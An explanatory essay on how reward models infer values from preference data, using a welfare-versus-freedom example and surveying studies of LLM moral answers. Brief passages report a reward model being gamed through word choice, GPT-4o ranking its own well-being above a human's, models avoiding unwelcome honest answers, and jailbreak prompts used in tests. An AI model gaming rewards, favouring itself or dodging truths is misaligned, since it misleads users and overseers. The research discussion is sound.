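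Each recorded choice carries a penalty of $-\ln P$, where $P$ is the probability the reward model gave that choice. The penalty is about 0.13 for a choice the model gave a probability of 88%, and about 2.13 for one it gave 12%. Training adjusts the model's scores to make the average penalty as low as possible. The calculation uses no information about why people chose as they did.

### Three rewards that fit equally well

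Suppose developers do ask raters to compare societies. Each description gives the members' average welfare, W, and their freedom, F, each on a scale from 0 to 10. W covers everything that makes the members' lives go well. The raters are pluralists who value both, so they choose according to W + F. But in every society they see, W equals F. The real world is a little like this, since people in freer countries tend to be better off.

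The reward model could learn r = W + F, r = 2W (a welfarist's reward), or r = 2F (which ignores welfare). All three give a society with W = F = 7 a score of 14, and one with W = F = 3 a score of 6. They predict every choice in the data with the same probabilities, so they have the same penalty, and more comparisons of this kind wouldn't separate them.

They disagree as soon as welfare and freedom come apart:

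| | r = W + F | r = 2W | r = 2F |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfree society (W = 10, F = 0) | 10 | 20 | 0 |
| Free society (W = 6, F = 6) | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Predicted chance that a rater picks the unfree society | 12% | 99.97% | 0.0006% |

Any reward of the form *a*W + (2 − *a*)F fits the data equally well, and it scores the unfree society higher when *a* is above 1.2.

Training still has to produce one of these rewards, and which one it produces may have nothing to do with the raters. Many training methods favour small weights. If the method picks the reward with the smallest sum of squared weights, it will choose W + F, which happens to be right. If the raters made the same choices but freedom were recorded on a scale from 0 to 100, the same method would choose roughly 0.02W + 1.98F, with F converted back to its original scale, and welfare would hardly count.

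### What feedback datasets contain

Real feedback is much more varied than this, so one might hope that it includes enough happy unfree societies and miserable free ones to settle the weights. Obi, Pant and colleagues (2024), in *Value Imprint*, examined three public datasets for the values they contain. Five researchers labelled 6,501 items from HH-RLHF, a dataset of chatbot conversations released by the AI company Anthropic. Each item received one label:

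| Value | Share of items |
|---|---|
| Information seeking | 36.96% |
| Wisdom and knowledge | 30.75% |
| Duty and accountability | 9.52% |
| Civility and tolerance | 7.61% |
| Empathy and helpfulness | 6.09% |
| Well-being and peace | 5.94% |
| Justice, human and animal rights | 3.12% |

The researchers then trained a classifier on these labels and ran it on all three datasets, more than 400,000 items in total. When they checked 500 of its labels by hand, 84% were right. Information and knowledge dominated in all three datasets.

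Obi and colleagues labelled both the answers that raters chose and those they rejected, so a share of 5.94% for well-being means that about one item in seventeen was mainly about well-being, not that raters favoured it 5.94% of the time. The audit can't show which value raters preferred when two conflicted, which a reward model would need to learn in order to compare the ruler's society with a free one.

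There seems to be no public feedback dataset in which people compare whole societies, and no audit that has looked for such comparisons in existing datasets. Some conversations in those datasets must touch on related questions, because people ask chatbots about censorship, dictators and *Brave New World*. But a rater comparing two answers about censorship may prefer the one that is clearer, more polite or more accurate, whatever she thinks of censorship itself.

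Standard tests of reward models wouldn't reveal the gap either. RewardBench, a widely used one, averages scores for ordinary chat, difficult chat, safety and reasoning, and all three rewards in the example could do equally well on such questions. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026), which analyses five reward models in detail, makes the related point that a better score on the usual benchmarks doesn't guarantee less social bias.

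### What the model brings from pretraining

Developers usually build a reward model from a language model, which has already learned associations in pretraining. When the feedback doesn't settle a question, those associations may determine the reward model's scores.

Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) show how much this can matter in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*. They took ten leading reward models, some based on Google's Gemma and others on Meta's Llama, and had each score every word or word fragment in its vocabulary as a one-word reply to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" In earlier work, some of the same researchers had found that a Gemma-based reward model gave its highest scores to versions of "Love" and a Llama-based one to versions of "Freedom", even though the same developer had trained both with the same preference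 data.

Across 54 versions of the question, Llama-based reward models ranked words about individual achievement and independence higher than Gemma-based ones did, and words about relationships lower. On average, 2.33 of the Llama models' ten top-scoring words were about individual achievement or independence, compared with none for the Gemma models.

The researchers then trained their own pairs of reward models, using the same data and settings for a small Llama model and a small Gemma model. The gap between the two narrowed early in training, then held steady from about a third of the way through. Removing most of the gap took roughly 100,000 comparisons, and even then reward models based on a third family, Qwen, differed from the other two. Another team's Llama and Gemma reward models were still far apart after more than 630,000 comparisons, although that team's method is designed to preserve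 more of the original language model.

Calling freedom the greatest thing ever is very different from preferring a free society to a happier unfree one, and the group of words that includes "freedom" also includes "success" and "skills". But the experiment otherwise closely matches the problem of W and F, because identical human choices led to different values, and the difference came from something the raters never saw. Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*, used a different method, based on a theory of how people balance honesty and politeness, and also found that the choice of base model and pretraining data had more lasting effects than the choice of feedback dataset.

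A language model may not distinguish welfare from freedom. *Value Entanglement* (2026) had models rate sentences for moral, grammatical and economic value, and reports that some models conflate these kinds of value. If a reward model's score is based on a single representation of how good a society sounds, it may score the ruler's society without representing anything that corresponds to W or F.

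### Pooling raters who disagree

The discussion so far has assumed that all raters are pluralists. Real raters presumably include some welfarists, and developers usually train the reward model on everyone's choices combined, without identifying who made each one.

Suppose half the raters (welfarists) choose by W and half (pluralists) choose by W + F. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, welfarists will pick the unfree society (10, 0) over the free one (6, 6) 98% of the time, and pluralists will do so 12% of the time, so 55% of all choices will favour the unfree society. A reward model fitted to these choices will score it only 0.2 higher, as if everyone found the two societies almost equally good. A single rater with those scores would count a unit of freedom as worth 0.63 units of welfare, although every actual rater counts it as worth either 0 or 1.

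Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call the rater's identity "hidden context", meaning information that affects people's choices but isn't given to the reward model. They prove that Bradley-Terry training then ranks options by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by its average probability of beating the others. The proof assumes that the model can give each option any score and that raters compare every pair equally often.

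The Borda count can depend on what else is on the list. Suppose 60% of raters are welfarists, 40% are pluralists and nobody makes mistakes. In a straight comparison, the unfree society beats the free one by 60% to 40%. Now add a society that is just as free as the free one but slightly worse off:

| Society | Welfarists' ranking | Pluralists' ranking | Average share of comparisons won |
|---|---|---|---|
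| Unfree (10, 0) | 1st | 3rd | 60% |
| Free (6, 6) | 2nd | 1st | 70% |
| Free, slightly worse off (5, 6) | 3rd | 2nd | 20% |

The free society now has the highest score because everyone prefers it to the added society. No rater has changed their mind, and 60% still prefer the unfree society to the free one. So whoever decides which societies to include can unintentionally change the reward model's ranking.

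Paired choices also don't record how strongly people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users have high incomes and would slightly rather not read about Pell Grants, a US aid programme for students from poorer families, but a few need the information badly. A reward model trained on everyone's choices will learn to score answers higher when they leave it out. Similarly, if most raters slightly prefer the happier society and a minority regard the loss of freedom as a catastrophe, the data may show only which society each rater chose. The researchers prove that no method can always recover the raters' average valuation from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data.

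They also tested pooling on HH-RLHF, a dataset in which some raters chose the more helpful answer and others chose the less harmful one. They gave reward models pairs of answers to "jailbreak" prompts, which people write to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. A reward model trained on the helpfulness choices scored the harmful answer higher in 52.4% of cases, and one trained on the harmlessness choices did so in 3.7%. After training on both, the figure was 25.1%, which is probably much higher than the raters judging harmlessness would have wanted.

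The researchers propose having the reward model predict a range of scores for each option instead of a single one. Developers can then treat a wide range as a sign that raters disagree. This worked fairly well on HH-RLHF, where the answers themselves explained 89% and 77% of the variation in scores for the separate datasets but 53% for the combined one. The method would help with a mixture of welfarists and pluralists, but not with raters who agree and have only seen societies where W equals F, because it measures disagreement in the data rather than uncertainty about cases the data leave out.

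### How wording would enter the data

If people construct their answers on the spot, their choices will partly reflect how the question is framed. *Fair Like Us?* (2026) gives an example from the division of goods. When the question about fairness used a threshold, 73% of human participants judged their share fair, but only 31% did when it used a comparison. Most of the language models in the study shifted in the same direction, but DeepSeek-R1's rate rose from 25% to 46%.

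Siththaranjan and colleagues show that a reward model will usually still rank options by their average value if raters' errors are random and follow the same pattern for every option. But many errors in experiments on societies aren't like this. Someone who worries about overcrowding, despite instructions to ignore it, will mark down only large populations. With enough raters like her, the reward model will learn that large populations are bad, and more data will reinforce this error.

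The effect of the wording also depends on where it appears. The reward model may never receive wording that is in the raters' instructions, so that wording becomes part of the hidden context. If the wording is in the answers, the reward model can learn to score the words themselves. For example, if raters recoil from the word "subjects", the reward model may learn to give low scores to any answer containing it. The language model could then get a higher score by calling the same people "residents", without recommending a different society.

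### Principles that raters didn't supply

Besides using human raters, many developers write down how their models should behave and have a model choose between answers according to those principles. They can then train on these choices as they would on human ones. They can also put instructions in a system prompt, a text that the model receives before the user's question.

In the example with W and F, a single principle could settle what the raters left open. If the developer writes that the model should respect people's right to run their own lives, a model applying that principle might prefer an answer that defends the free society at (6, 6) over one that defends the unfree society at (10, 0). Training on that preference rules out r = 2W. The chatbot would then sound like a pluralist, and the raters might well be pluralists too, but the weight on freedom would have come from the developer.

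Principles can also set higher standards than people hold each other to. According to *Frontier LLMs Split*, a summary of tests on ethical dilemmas, Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models sets a standard of honesty "substantially higher" than human norms. If Claude refuses to recommend a society built on a comforting lie, the refusal may reflect that constitution more than the average rater's views.

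Experiments suggest that written principles are effective at guiding models. *Right vs. Right* (2024) tested models on dilemmas between two good things, such as truth and loyalty, and found that stating which value should win guided them better than giving examples of the desired choices. *Constitutional Value Potentials* (2026) keeps a user's request fixed and changes only which of two values, such as well-being and autonomy, the system prompt puts first. The same method could show how easily one sentence from a developer changes a model's ranking of a free and an unfree society.

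The Decoder's *Same prompt, different morals* reports that a broad instruction to think in terms of duties and rules made models much more sceptical of arguments from good consequences, while the opposite instruction had a weaker effect.

Even an explicit principle such as "respect autonomy" leaves open whether autonomy matters as part of welfare or apart from it.

### Language models and the experience machine

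Researchers and hobbyists have put some of the classic questions to language models directly. Their results describe what the models answer, which isn't the same as what a reward model scores. Christian and colleagues give a formula for the difference. If training works as intended, then

$$\pi_{\text{trained}}(\text{answer}) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(\text{answer}) \times e^{\beta r(\text{answer})}$$

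Here $\pi$ is the probability that a language model gives an answer, before or after training, and $\beta$ controls how far training can move the model. Suppose the untrained model picks the free society 90% of the time, the reward model scores the opposite answer 1 point higher, and $\beta$ is 1. Training lowers the odds of picking the free society from 9 to 1 to about 3.3 to 1, so the trained model still picks it 77% of the time, even though the reward model scores that answer lower.

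The models unanimously rejected the experience machine. *How different LLMs answered PhilPapers 2020 survey*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 and Grok-2 all refused to plug in when asked how they would answer "if you had opinions". Opper's *Should you plug into the Experience Machine?* asked six newer models whether to plug in for life "to maximize your own well-being". GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Grok 4.3, Perplexity Sonar Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and Kimi K2.6 all voted no.

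The six gave much the same reason, that well-being includes real achievements and relationships as well as pleasant feelings. Taken at face value, this means they reject hedonism but could still be welfarists, like Ann. But three of the six named Nozick, whom the question hadn't mentioned, so they may have been repeating the standard textbook verdict. Opper also ran the exercise as a debate and reports agreement "after discussion", so their answers may not be independent.

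Nobody seems to have given language models the versions that changed people's minds, such as De Brigard's reversed story or the stranger who has spent half his life in a machine. These would be a better test, because a model that had only memorised Nozick's conclusion would reject the machine in every version, while one that had learned how people judge would reject it much more often in some versions than in others.

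### Numbers of lives

There seem to be no published tests of how language models rank populations of different sizes. The nearest evidence comes from *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025), which estimated the values implied by models' choices. The researchers wrote 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world, from receiving a pet parrot to AIs gaining the right to own property. They then asked 23 models to choose between pairs of descriptions by replying only "A" or "B", and presented each pair in both orders.

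The researchers used these choices to estimate a utility for each outcome. Their formula, which is related to the Bradley-Terry formula, lets each utility vary randomly around an average. It fitted the larger models' choices well. Fewer than 1% of sampled triples contained a cycle, where a model prefers *x* to *y*, *y* to *z* and *z* to *x*. When the largest models answered open-ended questions, they named the option with the highest estimated utility more than 60% of the time.

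To see how models trade lives against lives, the researchers varied the number of people, *N*, and fitted the curve

$$U_X(N) = a_X \ln N + b_X$$

for each group X. On this curve, going from 10 people to 100 adds as much utility as going from 1,000 to 10,000. That looks like the insensitivity to large numbers that people show, but it isn't evidence against totalism, because the logarithm still ranks more lives above fewer. The curve may only mean that the model chooses less consistently between 9,000 and 10,000 lives than between 10 and 1,010. The outcomes also concern the lives of particular groups, such as people from one country, rather than how many people a society should have.

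The curves give an exchange rate between groups. If *a* is the same for groups X and Y, the model is indifferent between *N* people from X and *M* from Y when

$$\frac{N}{M} = e^{(b_Y - b_X)/a}$$

Mazeika and colleagues report that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, and that it valued its own well-being above that of a middle-class American. An impartial welfarist would reject both valuations. But under the formula, a small preference can produce a large exchange rate. A difference of 0.23 in *b* gives a rate of about 1.3 if *a* is 1, and a rate of 10 if *a* is 0.1. A model whose choices depend little on the number of lives at stake will therefore seem to value some groups far more than others.

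The wording of the question may also matter. A commenter on *Frontier LLM Race/Sex Exchange Rates*, a later rerun of the method, cites experiments suggesting that models interpret "which would you prefer" as asking which news would be more welcome, rather than which outcome they would bring about. The commenter thinks that models have fairly consistent preferences, but that the framing changes their size and probably their direction. The rerun found large differences between newer models. The Claude models were closest to GPT-4o, several others were much more even-handed, and only Grok 4 Fast treated all groups alike.

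*The Greatest Good Benchmark* (2025) measured two parts of utilitarian thinking. Most models strongly endorsed impartial concern for everyone's good and strongly rejected harming some people to help others. This combination did not match the views of ordinary people or any of the moral theories in the comparison. Neither part involves a choice between total and average welfare.

### Inequality and desert

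When language models divide goods, they seem to put less weight on equality than people do. *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models* (2025) gave GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3 70B ten allocation problems that people had also answered. People tended to choose divisions that reduced inequality. The models chose the equal division only when it was also envy-free, meaning that nobody would prefer somebody else's share. GPT-4o's answers were closest to people's. *Fair Like Us?* describes the earlier result similarly, saying that models gave more priority than people to total welfare and to avoiding waste.

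This gap would be surprising if human feedback simply passed on raters' views about distribution. Raters may be rewarding correct calculations, and an allocation problem full of numbers looks like an exercise in finding the largest total. This explanation is a guess, but if it is right, the model has again learned something about societies from people's judgments of an answer.

Models also treat desert differently from people. In *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025), people and models chose which of two patients should receive a transplant, and the models often disagreed with the human majority when considerations conflicted. For many models, for instance, no number of dependent children could make up for a patient's serious crimes, whereas people were willing to weigh one against the other. These models treated desert as more absolute than people did, which would be surprising if feedback had taught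 them to maximise welfare.

### Freedom

The evidence on freedom is scattered. *Growth First, Care Second?* (2026) made models choose between two options in everyday dilemmas, and suggests that they favor growth and autonomy over care and connection. *Right vs. Right* found that models put the community before the individual in 72% of cases. These results don't contradict each other, since moving away from one's family for a job is very different from paying taxes. But neither paper tests a choice between being free and being happy.

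*PoliticsBench* (2026) includes a sample role-play closer to the ruler's society. In it, a Grok model argues that accepting the benefits of surveillance would sacrifice "soul-level freedom" along with social trust and human potential. Asked about this afterwards, it attributes its position to its developer, xAI, and to a principle of putting "curiosity and liberty over control". That explanation may be right, but a language model can produce a plausible account of its training without access to it. It is also unclear, as usual, whether the objection goes beyond welfare, because people who lose trust and potential are probably worse off.

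A model's stated values may also differ from what it does. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) made 20 models carry out the tasks they chose instead of only ranking them. The models avoided questions where an honest answer would be unwelcome, and several of their preferences had no obvious source in their training objectives. A chatbot that says it values truth when asked about the experience machine may still avoid telling a user something painful.

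### Pluralism or an open question

Feedback would plausibly make a model a pluralist. Most people in the experiments gave some weight to freedom, reality or desert, and raters come from the same public. Pretraining also includes a vast amount of writing that praises liberty and condemns tyranny, even happy tyrannies like Huxley's. That writing covers many more combinations of welfare and freedom than the example did.

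Language models also seem to be good at picking up what people want. In *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, Jagelka, Luttmer and Schwartzstein (2026) showed pairs of life stories to GPT-5.4 and to a broadly representative sample of Americans, and asked which life they would prefer for themselves. The stories differed in features such as income, length of life and working conditions. The model's choice predicted a person's choice better than another person's choice did. So a model can learn how people commonly trade off the parts of a life from ordinary text, without a special dataset.

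But these lives were much like those people already lead. The model could learn from plenty of writing about jobs and incomes, and the researchers could check its choices against those of people who understood the options. Hardly anyone has written from experience about a society where a ruler's choices are always as good as one's own. If people have no settled view of such a society, the model has nothing to match, however well it predicts choices between ordinary lives.

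Models' answers also differ from what a simple transfer of human values would produce. They match most people's answers about the experience machine, but give less weight to equality and treat some considerations about desert as more absolute. Reward models trained on the same choices still differ according to their base model. A current chatbot will therefore probably answer that a free society is better than an equally happy unfree one. How much happiness it would trade for freedom is much less certain, as is whether a chatbot built on another base model would trade the same amount.

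Even if the feedback covered every combination of happiness and freedom, a reward model might not be able to learn from it whether raters care about welfare alone. Suppose each society is described by its happiness, H, and its freedom, F, and raters always choose the society with the higher H + F. The raters could be pluralists who equate welfare with happiness and also value freedom, or welfarists who count freedom as part of welfare. Both would give every society the same score, so their choices would be identical.

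This would make no difference if the chatbot only ranked societies, but it would matter if somebody asked it for personal advice. Suppose a woman could live under the ruler with a happiness of 9 and no freedom, or elsewhere with a happiness of 8 and a freedom of 2. A welfarist would say she would be better off elsewhere, by 10 to 9. A pluralist would say she would be better off under the ruler, while still judging the other society to be better.

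### Data that would settle more of it

The first comparisons to collect are ones in which welfare and freedom vary independently. Even one such pair would do much to distinguish the rewards W + F, 2W and 2F. If 100 raters who value W + F compared the unfree society at (10, 0) with the free one at (6, 6), about 12 would choose the unfree society. The reward 2W predicts that all of them would, and 2F predicts that none would.

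One pair can't show whether the effects of freedom and welfare simply add up, so researchers would need a grid that combines several levels of each. *Is LLM's Moral Decision Compositional?* (2026) did this for moral considerations such as loyalty and care. It combined four levels of one with four levels of the other and fitted a straight-line formula to a model's verdicts. The ratio of the slopes showed that one unit of loyalty had about the same effect on that model's verdicts as 1.57 units of care. Gaps between the formula and the verdicts show where the effects don't simply add up. A grid for freedom and welfare could show, for example, that freedom counts for little in a starving society and a great deal in a comfortable one.

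Layard and Oparina (2026), in *What is the public's social welfare function?*, surveyed 2,068 people in the UK about the distribution of life satisfaction instead of income. The median answer corresponds roughly to adding up the square roots of people's satisfaction, so the same increase counts about twice as much for someone at a very low level as for someone at the top. Developers could check whether a reward model's scores follow a similar curve.

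To tell a pluralist from a welfarist with a broad view of welfare, developers would have to ask raters to judge both the societies and the lives in them. They could then train a separate reward model on each set of answers and check whether the free society still scored higher when the lives scored equally. They would also need to record who gave each answer and how the question was worded, so that they don't mistake a disagreement between people for one person's moderate opinion.

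Developers could look for gaps in the data without collecting more feedback by training several reward models on the same choices, starting from different base models, and having each score the ruler's society. If the scores agree, either the feedback determined them or the base models share a bias. If the scores disagree as much as they did over "Love" and "Freedom", something other than the raters' choices is determining them.
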